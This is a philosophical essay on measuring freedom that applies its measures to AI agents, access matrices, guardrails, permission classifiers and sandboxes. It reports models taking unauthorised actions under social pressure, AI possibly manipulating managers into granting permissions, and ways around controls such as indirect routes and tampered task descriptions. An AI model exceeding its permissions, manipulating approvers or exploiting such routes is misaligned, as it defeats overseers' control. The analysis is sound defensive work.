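To say that one person is freer than another, we have to add up what each is free to do. Steiner addressed this problem in *How Free* (1983), which opens with comparisons that are easier to make than to defend. He asks whether a poor farmer in the Appalachians is really freer than an inmate of a comfortable modern prison, and whether the citizens of classical Athens were freer than people in today's welfare states.

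A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose there are three things Ruth might do on Saturday. She might go into the spare room at noon (*c*), have tea with a neighbour at two (*a*) and play tennis at four (*b*). If nobody interferes, she has eight combinations to choose from: nothing, *a*, *b*, *ab*, *c*, *ca*, *cb* and *cab*. The owner could interfere in three ways:

- **Bricks.** He walls up the doorway, so Ruth can't do *c*.
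- **Detention.** He leaves the door open, but he locks anyone who goes in inside until midnight. Ruth can do *c*, but not together with *a* or *b*.
- **Unreliable lock.** He fits an electronic lock that gives Ruth one try, with an even chance of opening. If it stays shut, she can still have tea and play tennis.

### Steiner's fraction

Steiner divides the number of actions a person is free to do by that number plus the number that other people prevent her from doing:

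freedom = F / (F + U)

In *On the Relationship Between Freedom and Justice*, Liedtke (2025) gives the example of a man with four freedoms and six unfreedoms, who scores 4/10. Ruth scores 2/3 with the bricks. She scores 3/3 with the detention because she can do each of the three things, even though she would lose the whole afternoon if she went into the room. She also scores 3/3 with the unreliable lock, since it is possible for her to get in.

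Carter explains that we need to count unfreedoms as well as freedoms because some actions exist in one society and not in another. Nobody in ancient Greece could stop anyone from flying to Paris, because there were no planes. Someone today may have more freedoms than an ancient Greek but also more unfreedoms, which a count of freedoms alone would leave out. Carter suggests that new rules can create new actions, as new machines do. Other things being equal, a society where people know chess and are allowed to play it would be freer than one where nobody has heard of the game.

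But this is a reason to count unfreedoms somehow, not to use this particular fraction. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, points out that Steiner relies on two principles: people are freer the more they can do, and less free the more others prevent them from doing. Many other formulas satisfy both, such as F − U or F / (1 + U). Kramer squares the top of Steiner's fraction because he thinks what people can do should count for more.

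The choice of formula can change who counts as freer. Suppose Ruth has two freedoms and one unfreedom, while her cousin in a bigger town has ten freedoms and eight unfreedoms. Ruth is freer on Steiner's fraction, with 0.67 against 0.56, but her cousin is freer on each of the other three formulas. Steiner's fraction also gives a full score to anyone with no unfreedoms, so two such people count as equally free even if one can do far more.

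Garnett would leave unfreedoms out of the formula. He counts natural obstacles as well as human ones, so everyone is unfree to do infinitely many things, and only the number of freedoms differs between people. All these formulas rank Ruth's three Saturdays in the same order, because the list of actions is the same each time and every extra freedom means one fewer unfreedom.

### Carter's count of combinations

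Carter keeps Steiner's fraction but applies it to combinations of actions, because a penalty can make a combination impossible while leaving each action in it possible on its own. He weights each combination by the probability that nobody will prevent it. Liedtke notes that Steiner has since accepted the change.

With the bricks, Ruth has the four combinations that leave out *c*. With the detention she has five, because she can also do *c* by itself. With the unreliable lock, she has the four without *c* and a 50% chance of having each of the four that include *c*, so the expected number is 4 + (4 × ½) = 6. Her scores are therefore 4/8, 5/8 and 6/8.

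Carter's count reflects both the detention and how reliably the owner enforces it. If he catches a tenant with probability *p*, Ruth's expected number of combinations is 8 − 3*p*. When *p* is 2/3, this number is six, the same as with the unreliable lock.

The detention leaves Ruth only slightly more freedom than the bricks do, and the relative difference shrinks as the list of later actions grows. If she had ten possible actions after noon instead of two, and the detention ruled out all of them, there would be 2,048 combinations. The bricks would leave 1,024, the detention 1,025 and the unreliable lock an expected 1,536. A penalty that rules out every later action therefore reduces her freedom almost as much as a wall does. This does much to answer the complaint that strict theorists can't take a death threat seriously.

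Cote warns against reading the scores of 4, 5 and 6 as equal steps in freedom. If one person earns $20 and another earns $10, we know who is richer and by how much, but not that the richer one is twice as well off. Similarly, we can learn from the number of combinations that the detention comes between the bricks and the lock, but not that it comes exactly halfway. Carter thinks his scores measure amounts of freedom as well as ranking them. Cote argues that this requires freedom to rise in strict proportion to the extent of available action, and Carter hasn't shown that it does.

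Economists have found a different argument for counting options. In work that Cote describes, Pattanaik and Xu assumed that all people with only one option are equally unfree, that two options give more freedom than one, and that giving two people the same new option doesn't change which of them is freer. The only ranking that satisfies all three assumptions is a plain count of options. They took this as a reason to doubt the assumptions, because a plain count implies that a choice between a red car and a blue car offers as much freedom as a choice between a car and a train.

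### What counts as one action

The scores also depend on how we divide what people do into actions. If we count going into the spare room as two actions, opening the door and stepping inside, the bricks reduce Ruth's score on Steiner's fraction to 2/4 instead of 2/3, though they keep her out of the same room. We could likewise count a trip to the supermarket as two actions or twenty.

Carter first ensures that describing an action in a new way doesn't create a new freedom. A driver who signals a turn by hand moves an arm, puts it out of the window and signals. The philosopher Alvin Goldman would count three actions, but Donald Davidson would count one action with three descriptions, and Carter follows Davidson. He then divides space and time into small equal units, so that the number of possible movements is finite. He also gives an action more weight if its foreseeable effects take up more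 space and time. Someone who can start an avalanche by clapping has more freedom in this respect than someone whose clap only makes a noise. If two actions would have the same effects, as when someone could fire the same shot with either hand, he counts those effects once.

Garnett objects that Carter has no reason for some of these steps except that they keep the total finite. Nothing in Carter's theory determines how big the units should be. It is also unclear why he leaves out unforeseeable effects when he doesn't generally treat ignorance as a limit on freedom. Garnett would count the most specific actions that a person could perform if she tried. Nobody can control the path of every particle in her arm, so the list is finite, and it is longer for people with more precise control. This solution is neater, but it implies that clumsiness and ignorance limit freedom even when nobody else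 caused them, which most strict theorists don't accept.

Measuring actions by the space they take up also seems to miss their variety. Cote compares a city full of pizzerias with one where a Thai restaurant stands next to a Korean one. The pizzerias offer less variety, even though they may be miles apart. And someone at a computer can watch a film, mark essays or play chess without leaving the chair. Carter can explain that a second brand of detergent adds little freedom because people would use it to do much the same thing in the same place, but that explanation doesn't fit these cases.

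Cote prefers to leave open what an option is and choose a list to suit the question. That works well enough for Ruth's Saturday, where the three actions are separate parts of a day. But if two people use different lists to compare two countries, they may disagree about which is freer, and Cote's approach has no rule for choosing between their lists.

### A weight for ease

A graded account needs a way to count an action as partly open. The simplest way is to give each action a weight from 0 to 1 according to how easy it is, then add up the weights. Tea and tennis get 1 each. In the bricks case, *c* gets 0, so Ruth's total is 2. In the unreliable lock case, we could give *c* a weight of 0.5, which makes the total 2.5. In the detention case, the total is 2 + *w*, where *w* is the weight of *c* when doing it means losing *a* and *b*.

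So Ruth is freer with the detention than with the unreliable lock if *w* is above 0.5, and less free if *w* is below 0.5. We still have to say what determines *w*.

Ruth's own preferences could set *w*. If she finds tea and tennis dull, *w* would be close to 1. If the neighbour is emigrating on Sunday, it would be much lower. But then Ruth could become freer just by losing interest in tennis, which is the problem of the contented slave again. Using a reasonable person's preferences would avoid this, but we would have to decide how much a reasonable person minds missing tea.

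A social scientist might prefer to base *w* on how many people the detention deters. If 100 tenants used to go into the room and 30 still do, *w* would be 0.3. But Carter points out in *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (2007) that an offer of $10,000 for not parking in a certain space will normally deter many more people than a $10 fine for parking there. If *w* were based on deterrence, the offer would count as taking away more freedom than the fine.

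Setting *w* to Ruth's chance of getting into the room doesn't work either. The door always opens, so *w* would be 1, and the measure, like Steiner's fraction, would not count the detention.

We could instead set *w* to the share of the combinations containing *c* that the detention leaves open, which is one in four, or 0.25. Ruth's totals are then 2, 2.25 and 2.5, which have the same order and even spacing as Carter's 4, 5 and 6. In this example, Carter's count is equivalent to one way of choosing the weights, and it doesn't require us to know what anyone wants. A graded theorist could reply that this is a flaw, since *w* stays at 0.25 whether Ruth would miss an ordinary cup of tea or her last chance to say goodbye.

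### Weakness of will

Cote also lets options be partly open, but he bases the degree on probability instead of cost. An option is more accessible the more likely a person is to carry it out if she intends to. He adds up these probabilities over whole courses of action. If Ruth always sticks to her plans, her three Saturdays score 4, 5 and 6, as they do for Carter.

The condition "if she intends to" matters when the owner posts a guard only for tenants who take an interest in the room. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that Ruth will take an interest. Cote reads Carter's formula as using the overall chance that the guard is there, also 1 per cent, which would give her an expected 7.96 combinations. Cote's own measure gives her four, which is clearly the better answer. Carter could also arrive at four, since he and Shnayderman ask what would happen if a person tried.

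The two measures give different totals for people who don't do what they set out to do. In Cote's main example, Willy and Regina can each spend every evening of a week on job applications, logic problems or an essay, or go out drinking with friends. Both have resolved to work. Regina does what she decides, but Willy usually gives in to temptation. Nobody stops him from working, so counting available options gives both of them a total of four. On Cote's measure, if Willy works on only 40 per cent of the evenings when he means to, his total is 1 + (3 × 0.4) = 2.2, while Regina's is 4. If his friends then leave town and he works whenever he intends to, his total rises to 3, although he can no longer go drinking with them.

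This also helps with the sixty-page benefit form. If everyone who starts it intends to finish but half give up, the form halves their access to the money. We don't have to decide whether those who gave up really tried.

The obvious objection is that Willy's weakness is internal and nobody imposed it. Cote replies that other people can exploit such weaknesses, for example by waving cocaine under an addict's nose. He adds that internal and external causes always work together. A man can't get out of a pit both because it is too deep and because he can't jump high enough. The addict is a good example of how other people can limit freedom through someone's weakness. The pit is less convincing, because a strict theorist can agree that both causes matter and still ask whether somebody dug the pit.

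One might object that Willy's options are just as open as Regina's but less attractive, since he has to struggle to work and she doesn't. Cote answers that some people value the struggle. Willy might prefer his hard-won evenings to Regina's easy ones and still be less able to do what he decides. Cote also wants to keep how much freedom people have separate from how good their options are.

A defender of Carter could say instead that Willy has a limited supply of willpower. On this view, he can resist his friends on Monday or on Tuesday but not on both, so he has lost a combination of actions. Cote points out that this depends on a disputed psychological theory. On a rival theory, willpower is a skill in directing attention, and less skilled people are just less likely to succeed. If people were free only to do what they were certain to succeed in doing, nobody would be free to do anything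 except try.

Carter worries that, with measures like this, we can't tell which desires are obstacles without judging which aims are worthwhile. Cote replies that his measure needs only intentions and probabilities. It treats a workaholic who can't make himself take a holiday the same way as Willy. But it does let fear limit freedom. If two tenants intend to defy the same threat and one loses her nerve at the door, she counts as less free to go in than the other. Hobbes and most defenders of the strict test would deny this.

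### How secure the options are

The slave whose kind master will certainly never interfere gets a full score on any measure based on probability. Republicans think this is a mistake, and Cote proposes a measure for them of how robustly each option is available, meaning how much the world would have to change before the person lost it. An option scores 0 if the person doesn't have it now, and 1 if she would keep it under every change within some limit. Otherwise its score depends on the smallest change that would remove it.

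To compare such changes, Cote uses the philosopher David Lewis's account of statements about what would have happened. On this account, "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" is true if a world where he pressed it and war followed is more like ours than any where he pressed it and no war followed. Cote argues that our judgements about many such statements show how far other possible worlds are from ours, not just which are nearer.

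Suppose the slave has all eight combinations that Ruth would have without the bricks, but the master could take them away just by changing his mind, so each scores 0.1. Ruth has only four, but hers are secure and score 0.9 each. The slave's total is 0.8 and Ruth's is 3.6. On Carter's count, the slave has eight combinations and Ruth has four.

This measure has drawbacks, most of which Cote acknowledges. It doesn't distinguish Willy from Regina. It can rank one person as freer than another when each has only one thing she can do, though Cote is otherwise certain that people with no choice are equally unfree. It also leaves many comparisons undecided, because there is more than one reasonable way to judge how similar two possible worlds are, and Cote counts one person as freer only if every one of those ways gives that result.

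Carter and Shnayderman's example of a stabbing in the street raises a further problem. The stabbing would take only a small change in the world, and it would remove all the victim's options at once, so they all seem equally insecure. Cote suggests measuring how wide a range of nearby worlds leaves an option in place, instead of looking only for the nearest world in which the option is gone. This deals with the stabbing, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure that range for a real person. He concludes that we need both his measures because each captures something the other misses.

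### Who comes out freer

The measures give these results for Ruth's three Saturdays:

| Measure | Bricks | Detention | Unreliable lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steiner's fraction | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Carter's expected number of combinations | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Total weight for ease | 2 | 2 + *w* | 2.5 |

Ruth is least free with the bricks on every measure, so long as *w* is more than zero. We don't need to choose a measure to compare two people if one can do everything the other can, at least as easily, reliably and securely, and other people don't prevent her from doing more things than they prevent the other from doing. Someone who has just left prison, for example, will usually be freer on every measure than she was inside.

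The choice of test matters when each person is better off in a different way. Carter says he would be free to enter his neighbour's garden if, with a huge effort, he could climb over the two-metre wall. Suppose one tenant must climb a similar wall to reach the spare room, but always succeeds and still has the time and energy for tea and tennis, while another tenant has the unreliable lock. On Carter's count, the tenant with the wall is freer, with eight combinations against an expected six. If a graded theorist gives the climb a weight of 0.3, the tenant with the lock is freer, with 2.5 against 2.3.

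The measures can also differ on how much freer a reform makes people. Suppose a government stops preventing an action by force and instead imprisons everyone who does it, which rules out the ten other things they could have done. Steiner's fraction rises from 10/11 to 1, whereas Carter's count rises from 1,024 combinations of actions to 1,025. On a graded account, the gain depends on how much weight we give to an action that always leads to prison.

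## Access controls and permission sets: forbidden, discouraged or impossible

Computer systems restrict what programs can do mainly through rules. When an engineer says a program can't read a file, she may mean that someone has told it not to, that it lacks something the rules require, or that it has no command for reading the file. The legal philosopher Amedeo Conte drew similar distinctions for rules in general, and Carter compares them with Felix Oppenheim's account of unfreedom.

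Conte called a simple ban a deontic impossibility. "You can't cross on a red light" means you mustn't, though people do it every day. An anankastic impossibility arises when a rule makes one thing a precondition for another, as when you can't compete for a doctoral place without a degree. An eidetic impossibility comes from rules that define an activity. You can't score a goal in chess, because nothing in chess counts as a goal.

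Carter notes that an action can be impossible under the rules but possible in fact, and the reverse. A pedestrian can cross on red although the rules forbid it, and a lorry parked across the road may stop her from crossing on green. Oppenheim counts a ban only if the authorities punish people who break it, but in chess there is nothing to punish, because someone who stops following the rules is no longer playing.

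Suppose a company has a payroll file that lists everyone's salary, and it uses an AI agent, a system in which a language model decides what to do and other software carries out its decisions, to prepare reports. If the company tells the agent in writing not to read the file, it has imposed a ban, like the rule about the red light. If it requires a credential, such as a secret key, having the key is a precondition, like having a degree. If it gives the agent an interface with commands for holidays and expenses but none for salaries, the agent can't read a salary through that interface, just as a player can't score a goal in chess.

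Forgery complicates the comparison with the degree. The university could punish an applicant who presents a false certificate, but Carter isn't sure whether the applicant has broken the rule that requires a degree or only seemed to satisfy it. A stolen key raises the same question. Under the company's rules, a program with a stolen key still isn't entitled to read the payroll file, but the server will send it the file, and the strict test depends only on what the server will do.

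An agent that can open files directly can read the salaries even if the interface has no command for it. To find out whether something is impossible for the agent, we have to consider every route open to it, not just one set of rules.

### How a computer checks a request

Habitat Chronicles (2017) describes an everyday access check. Someone is editing a document in Microsoft Word and clicks "Save". What happens next has three steps:

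1. Word asks the operating system to write to the file.
2. The operating system looks up whether the user has permission to write to it.
3. The operating system either writes to the file or refuses.

The permissions in the second step form a table that computer scientists call an access matrix. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a version with a row for each subject, usually a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object, for example to read it or write to it. Commands begin by testing for certain rights, and if any of them is missing, the rest of the command doesn't run.

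An empty cell in an access matrix records that a program has no permission to read a file. It prevents the program from reading the file only if every route to the file passes through software that checks the matrix, and that software works properly. Otherwise the program may still be able to read the file, even though it is forbidden to.

### One payroll file, five controls

Suppose the payroll file has 1,200 records, one for each employee. The agent could start reading at 9 a.m., and we want to know whether it is free to read the whole file by 5 p.m. The company might use any of these controls:

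- **Instruction.** It tells the agent not to read the file but leaves the file open.
- **Log.** It leaves the file open, but a program records who reads it. At midnight, the program withdraws a reader's access to all company files for a week.
- **Approval prompt.** The agent has to ask a manager first. It can ask once a day, and she approves one such request in five.
- **Rate limit.** The server releases 100 records an hour, so the agent would have 800 by 5 p.m. and all 1,200 by 9 p.m.
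- **No credential.** The server releases records only to programs with a key. Nobody has issued the agent a key, and it has no other way to get one or to reach the file.

| Control | Strict test | Lost combinations | Success given an attempt | Graded cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Free | None | 100% | None, unless disobedience is itself a cost |
| Log | Free | Reading the file, then using company files in the next week | 100% | A week without files |
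| Approval prompt | Free if the manager would approve, otherwise unfree | All that include reading the file, if she would refuse | 20% | A request, a wait and a probable refusal |
| Rate limit | Unfree by 5 p.m., free by 9 p.m. | All that include having the whole file before 9 p.m. | 0% by 5 p.m., 100% by 9 p.m. | A twelve-hour wait |
| No credential | Unfree | All that include reading the file | 0% | Closed |

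The instruction works like the sign, and the log works like the fine. The rate limit resembles a slow lock, except that luck can't shorten the time the agent needs to collect all the records. It is a much weaker obstacle to someone who wants only one salary, because an agent that can choose which record to request can get the managing director's salary within a minute.

An agent that is only instructed not to take an action would still succeed 100 per cent of the time if it tried. How often it would try is a separate question. *Can Is Not May* (Celebi, 2026) reports an experiment with four language models and 7,427 trials. Under social pressure, and with only written rules to restrain them, the models took unauthorised actions 18.3 per cent of the time. The paper is a self-published preprint by a company-affiliated author, so the exact figure needs independent confirmation. Even if the rate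 had been zero, the models would still have been able to take those actions.

The approval prompt is harder to classify. The manager doesn't decide at random, so there is probably a fact about whether she would approve a given request on a given day. The 20 per cent figure is what we can expect without knowing that fact. Her answer may also depend on how the agent asks. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report on how people might lose control of AI systems, advise policymakers to plan for the possibility that future systems will manipulate people into giving them more permissions. If a better argument would persuade the manager, an agent that can produce one is freer to read the file than an agent that can't, even though both have the same permissions.

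### Code, prompts and guardrails

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users decide what their AI agents may do. Twelve have what Michael and Roesner call deterministic enforcement, in which either ordinary code or the user determines whether an action is allowed. Some of the others rely on AI guardrails, in which a second model evaluates what the agent is about to do.

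The difference matters most when an agent can try repeatedly. Suppose a guardrail catches 99 per cent of forbidden requests, each independently of the rest. An agent that makes 100 such requests has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Ordinary code normally gives the same answer to the same request, so repeating it doesn't help. But if the code contains a mistake, the agent can get through every time. Eleven of the 21 systems have formally precise policies, but none comes with a proof that the software enforces its policy correctly. The zero in the table for the missing credential therefore depends on code that has usually been tested but not proved correct.

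An approval prompt can be called deterministic because the software does exactly what the user decides, but the user may decide differently from one day to the next. Michael and Roesner warn that people often grant too much when they face many prompts. A manager who approves one request in five at 9 a.m. might approve nearly all of them by the fiftieth prompt of the day, even though no rule has changed.

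Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to reduce permission prompts by predicting users' answers. They asked 205 people which data they would let an AI assistant share in various situations, then built a model to predict their decisions. It was right 85.1 per cent of the time, or 66.9 per cent when it had no record of the person's earlier decisions. Even at the higher rate, it would get about one decision in seven wrong, sometimes by giving an agent data that the user would have withheld. The participants' decisions were also an imperfect standard, since they often granted too much or too little.

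Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. With its "Needs approval" setting on, the Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking. Michael and Roesner concluded that a language model had approved the action, and they found no way to prevent this except blocking the tool. So users who thought they were deciding were relying on a guardrail for some actions.

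Products from the same company could also differ greatly. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered. In its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions, and the agent opened Gmail freely. Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's own computer, had no setting for withdrawing access to a folder once it was granted. The log in the payroll example would have been hard to use there, because the penalty in that example is loss of access. These products change quickly, and Michael and Roesner could observe only their outward behavior.

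### What does a penalty cost a program?

A £500 fine is a burden to Ruth because she would like to spend the money on other things, but it is less clear what a software agent loses by going a week without company files.

The answer depends partly on what happens to the agent afterwards. Suppose the company shuts it down at 6 p.m. and starts a fresh copy with a new account the next morning. The agent that read the payroll file couldn't have used any files next week anyway, so losing access at midnight removes none of its combinations of actions. It is like a tenant who has no money or wages for the owner to take. If the agent keeps the same account and memory for months, it loses every later task that needs a company file that week. A strict theorist can work this out without knowing what the agent wants, or whether it wants anything.

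A graded theorist has to know how much the loss matters to the agent, and could try to infer the agent's preferences from its behaviour. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends a general approach of this kind. He argues that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and controls its actions through its own beliefs and desires. To test this, he says, we should ask whether describing the system this way explains its behaviour well. He doesn't claim to settle whether any current system qualifies. If one does, we could test which penalties change its choices and treat those as costs.

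However, deterrence is a poor measure of lost freedom, as Carter's parking space example showed. An agent may also be undeterred because nobody has told it about the penalty, and start avoiding the file when someone adds a sentence about the penalty to its instructions.

For people, we can set individual preferences aside and ask what a reasonable person would mind. We know enough about human life to say that most people would mind losing a month's income. We have no comparable idea of an ordinary life for software. The best substitute may be the agent's task. A reasonable chooser whose job was to finish a report by 5 p.m. would mind a twelve-hour wait but not losing access at midnight. But the company sets the task, so it could make the same penalty matter less, and the agent count as freer, by telling the agent to ignore everything after today. A master could similarly make a slave count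 as freer by teaching him to want less.

We could instead measure the time, computing power and fees an action requires, which don't depend on anyone's preferences. These measures are useful, but they don't show that the burden falls on the agent. If reading the file takes £3 worth of computing, the company pays the bill. So the graded account is weakest when the applicant is a program, though it describes the sixty-page benefit form better than the strict test does. We can still use it to say that a rate limit makes reading the file slower, but it gives us little basis for saying how much that limits the program's freedom.

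### Which parts make up the agent?

Wu and colleagues describe an AI agent as a language model with a system prompt, a memory and tools. The system prompt is the text that defines the agent's job, and the tools are programs that act on the outside world. When people discuss what "the agent" can do, they may mean the whole system or only the model.

On its own, the model only produces text. It can't open a file, but it can write a request to open one, which the surrounding software will carry out or refuse. The model may still be free to read the file, just as a library visitor who can't go into the stacks is free to read a book kept there if the librarian will fetch it for her.

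The choice of what to count as part of the agent matters more for credentials. Suppose the company puts the payroll key inside a reporting tool that answers any question the model sends it. Nobody issued the key to the model, and the model has never seen it, but it can use the tool to read every salary. The agent has the credential if we count the tool as part of it; otherwise, it lacks the credential but can still get the information by asking the tool. The company therefore can't make the payroll file safer by choosing a narrower definition of "agent".

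Where we draw the agent's boundary also affects how we describe the written instruction. If the system prompt is part of the agent, an instruction in it is an internal obstacle, like a fear that the owner planted in Ruth by hypnosis. The instruction comes from the company whether or not the prompt is part of the agent.

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. Suppose a model has learned never to read salary data, though it has the key and knows how to use it. As in Garnett's Brain Chip, somebody has changed what the agent will choose without blocking the action itself. Martin Luther is said to have refused to take back his criticism of the Catholic Church with the words "I can do no other". List thinks that Luther was able to take it back, but only by giving up his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. On this view, the model is able to read the salaries but unwilling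 to.

When a model always refuses to read a file, it can be hard to tell whether it is unwilling or unable. Training might have damaged its ability to write the request for the file, so that it would fail if it tried. One test is to reword the task. If the model then reads the file, it had the ability all along. If it still refuses, we have learned less, because another wording might have worked.

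Stix and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by focusing on a system's surroundings. They distinguish its affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its permissions, the authorisations to use its abilities through those affordances. A network connection to the payroll server would be an affordance, and an authorisation to download files over it would be a permission. Withdrawing the authorisation leaves the opportunity in place unless software enforces the withdrawal, whereas cutting the connection removes the opportunity.

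They recommend asking whether a system needs each affordance for its task, and then working out every action the affordance could enable. They also recommend giving the system only the permissions it needs, which computer scientists call least privilege. Listing every action is the difficult part, because what a system can bring about often depends on other programs and people.

### Permission and authority

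An agent has *permission* to do something if the system's rules let it perform the operation directly. Its *authority* is everything it can bring about, including through others. The computer scientist Mark Miller introduced this distinction in his thesis, with informal definitions. In *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues proposed formal ones for a small programming language.

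Consider three programs with these permissions:

| Program | What the rules let it do directly |
|---|---|
| A | Approve B's requests to read the payroll file; read C's summaries |
| B | Read the payroll file if A approves; write to a shared folder |
| C | Read the shared folder; write summaries |

A has no permission to read the payroll file, so its cell for that file in the access matrix is empty. But if A approves a request from B, B can copy salaries into the folder, C can include them in a summary, and A can read the summary. Learning the salaries may therefore be within A's authority.

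Under the same permissions, whether A can actually learn an individual salary depends on what B and C do. If B writes only the total wage bill to the folder, A can learn the total and nothing else. If B copies a given salary half the time, and C passes on 40 per cent of what B copies, A has a 20 per cent chance of learning that salary.

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, criticise analyses of access control that consider only how permissions connect programs to one another and to files. They say such analyses have led people to "prove" that capability systems, in which a program can use only the things it holds a reference to, can't enforce some basic policies, such as taking access back. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this supposed inability a myth. For example, suppose a manager can switch off the part of B that copies salaries. When she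 does, A loses its route to them, although nobody has edited the table of permissions.

The strict test is about authority, because its result depends on what other people are willing to do. If a neighbour has a key to the spare room and would let Ruth in, she is free to enter even though the owner never gave her a key. Similarly, A is free to learn the salaries if B and C would pass them on. A can also have permission to read a file without being free to read it, as when the server has broken down and nobody can.

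In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) applies a similar idea to companies with many AI agents. He draws an arrow from one agent to another if the second reads something the first can write, or if the two can communicate directly. He keeps only the arrows whose possible effects reach enough of the company to meet a threshold the company chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

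This method is deliberately cautious. Parisel counts every communication channel as two-way, because an agent that only receives a task can still influence the sender through its reply. He also stresses that a path doesn't mean anyone has used it or that it would give one agent command over another. So the graph can show a company where to look, but it overstates A's authority if B never copies individual salaries. It can also miss a real route if the company sets the threshold too high.

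### Can an agent misuse a key it doesn't have?

Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that an agent, however clever, can't misuse a credential it doesn't have. This is the main advantage of withholding a key over telling the agent not to use it. An instruction has to work every time the agent considers reading a protected file, and a guardrail has to catch every forbidden request, but withholding the key works even if the agent is determined to get in and nobody is watching.

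The claim is true of the key, but not always of what it protects. A never has the payroll key, but it can approve B's access and wait for the summary. Parisel calls this kind of power gatekeeping and notes that an ordinary permissions review may miss it. To make the salaries inaccessible to A, the company would have to break the path, for example by removing A's power to approve requests or ensuring that B never writes salaries to the folder.

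Someone also has to decide which permissions to withhold. In Noyan's system, an agent gets a permission only if it passes three checks. The agent's department must be allowed to have the permission, a classifier must predict from a description of the task that the agent needs it, and the company's policy must not prohibit the resulting combination of permissions. The classifier is a language model much smaller than the agents.

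Noyan tested the classifier on 100 tasks from an invented company. At the setting he used for his main comparison, it granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23 per cent of the tasks and withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 per cent. It would also give too much access if an attacker had tampered with the task description. So the agent can't use a key that the system withholds, but in some cases a misleading description could get it that key.

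To measure the benefit, Noyan gave each of fifteen permissions a weight of one, two or three according to its risk, and added up the weights of the permissions that the system removed. Compared with granting every permission, the departmental limits alone removed 27.9 per cent of the total weight, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4 per cent. The score somewhat resembles a measure of overall freedom, except that its weights reflect how dangerous each action is to the company. A system that withheld every permission would score 100 per cent and be useless, so Noyan says that the score needs to be read alongside the number of tasks that lack a permission they need.

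The score also counts only direct permissions. If the list of fifteen leaves out the power to approve B's requests, taking away A's payroll key improves the score by the same amount whether or not A can still reach the salaries through B.

### No general test for whether a right can spread

The three programs had fixed permissions, so we could trace the path from the payroll file to A by hand. In most real systems, programs can also create files, start other programs and pass on rights. Harrison and colleagues studied whether there is a general way to tell where a right might end up.

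In Harrison and colleagues' model, a system has a finite list of commands that can change the access matrix, for example by adding or deleting a right or by creating a new subject or object. A starting matrix is "safe" for a certain right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell where it wasn't before. Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every system, whether a starting matrix is safe for a given right.

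The proof shows that a permission system can imitate a Turing machine, which is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol on it becomes a right that the subject has to itself. Another right shows where the machine is on the tape and what state it is in. Commands imitate the machine's moves by adding and deleting rights, and they create a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. One particular right appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches its final state. No procedure can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can determine for every permission system whether a right will spread.

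The result is consistent with there being a fact about whether an agent could acquire a right. Somebody who tries all the possible sequences of commands, starting with the shortest, will eventually find one that spreads the right if any exists. If none does, the search may go on forever without showing that the system is safe. A strict theorist can therefore say that the agent is either free or unfree to acquire the right, but admit that we may have no way to find out which.

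No general procedure works for all systems, but some are easy to analyze. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) gives a small example in which Alice owns a file but has no right to read it. The only command that grants the right to read a file requires the granter to own the file and already have that right. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody will ever get it.

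Harrison and colleagues found a procedure for deciding whether a system is safe when every command makes only one change to the matrix, though they considered such systems unrealistic. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a particular system in the same year for which the question can be answered in time proportional to the system's size. The question is also answerable in principle for any real computer, because it can hold only so many files and programs, but Harrison and colleagues showed that answering it can still be extremely hard. The practical lesson is to design a system with rules simple enough to check, because a designer who starts with complicated rules may never be able to show that they are safe.

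Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which overturns its main result. The original question was whether a right could turn up in any new cell of the matrix, but the company cares only about the cell for its agent and the payroll file. Tripunitara and Li proved that no general procedure can answer that narrower question either.

Both results are about rights in the matrix, so they cover only part of an agent's authority. When B copies a salary into the shared folder, A gains information without gaining a right to the payroll file. Harrison and colleagues could represent this indirect reading with a command that briefly gives A the right and then deletes it, but somebody has to notice the route and add the command to the model.

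The owner of a file can usually give anyone the right to read it, so almost every system would count as unsafe if the analysis included everything the owner could do. Harrison and colleagues suggest leaving out the owner and anyone else she trusts not to pass the right on. This is sensible if those people would refuse. But the manager in the payroll example approves one request in five, and a company that leaves her out is assuming that the agent will never persuade her to grant access.

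## Sandboxes: what a software wall makes impossible

If a company can't trace every route from an agent to a file, it can instead run the agent in a sandbox, an environment with very few routes out. A program can act freely inside a sandbox, but every request it makes to the outside goes through software or hardware that it doesn't control. That software or hardware carries out only the requests that the designers provided for.

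Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, picture protection as a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door and a guard. In their simplest example, several programs share a computer and have to stay out of one another's memory. Suppose one program may use the 1,000 memory locations that start at number 5,000. The check works like this:

1. The supervisor, a program that manages the others, stores these two numbers in the processor.
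2. If the program asks for location 5,400, the hardware finds that it is in range and fetches the contents.
3. If the program asks for location 7,200, the hardware finds that it is out of range and refuses.
4. If the program tries to change the stored numbers to give itself more memory, the hardware refuses that too, because only the supervisor may change them.

The program can hand control to the supervisor and request more memory, which the supervisor can grant or refuse. Sandboxes can control access to files and network connections in much the same way.

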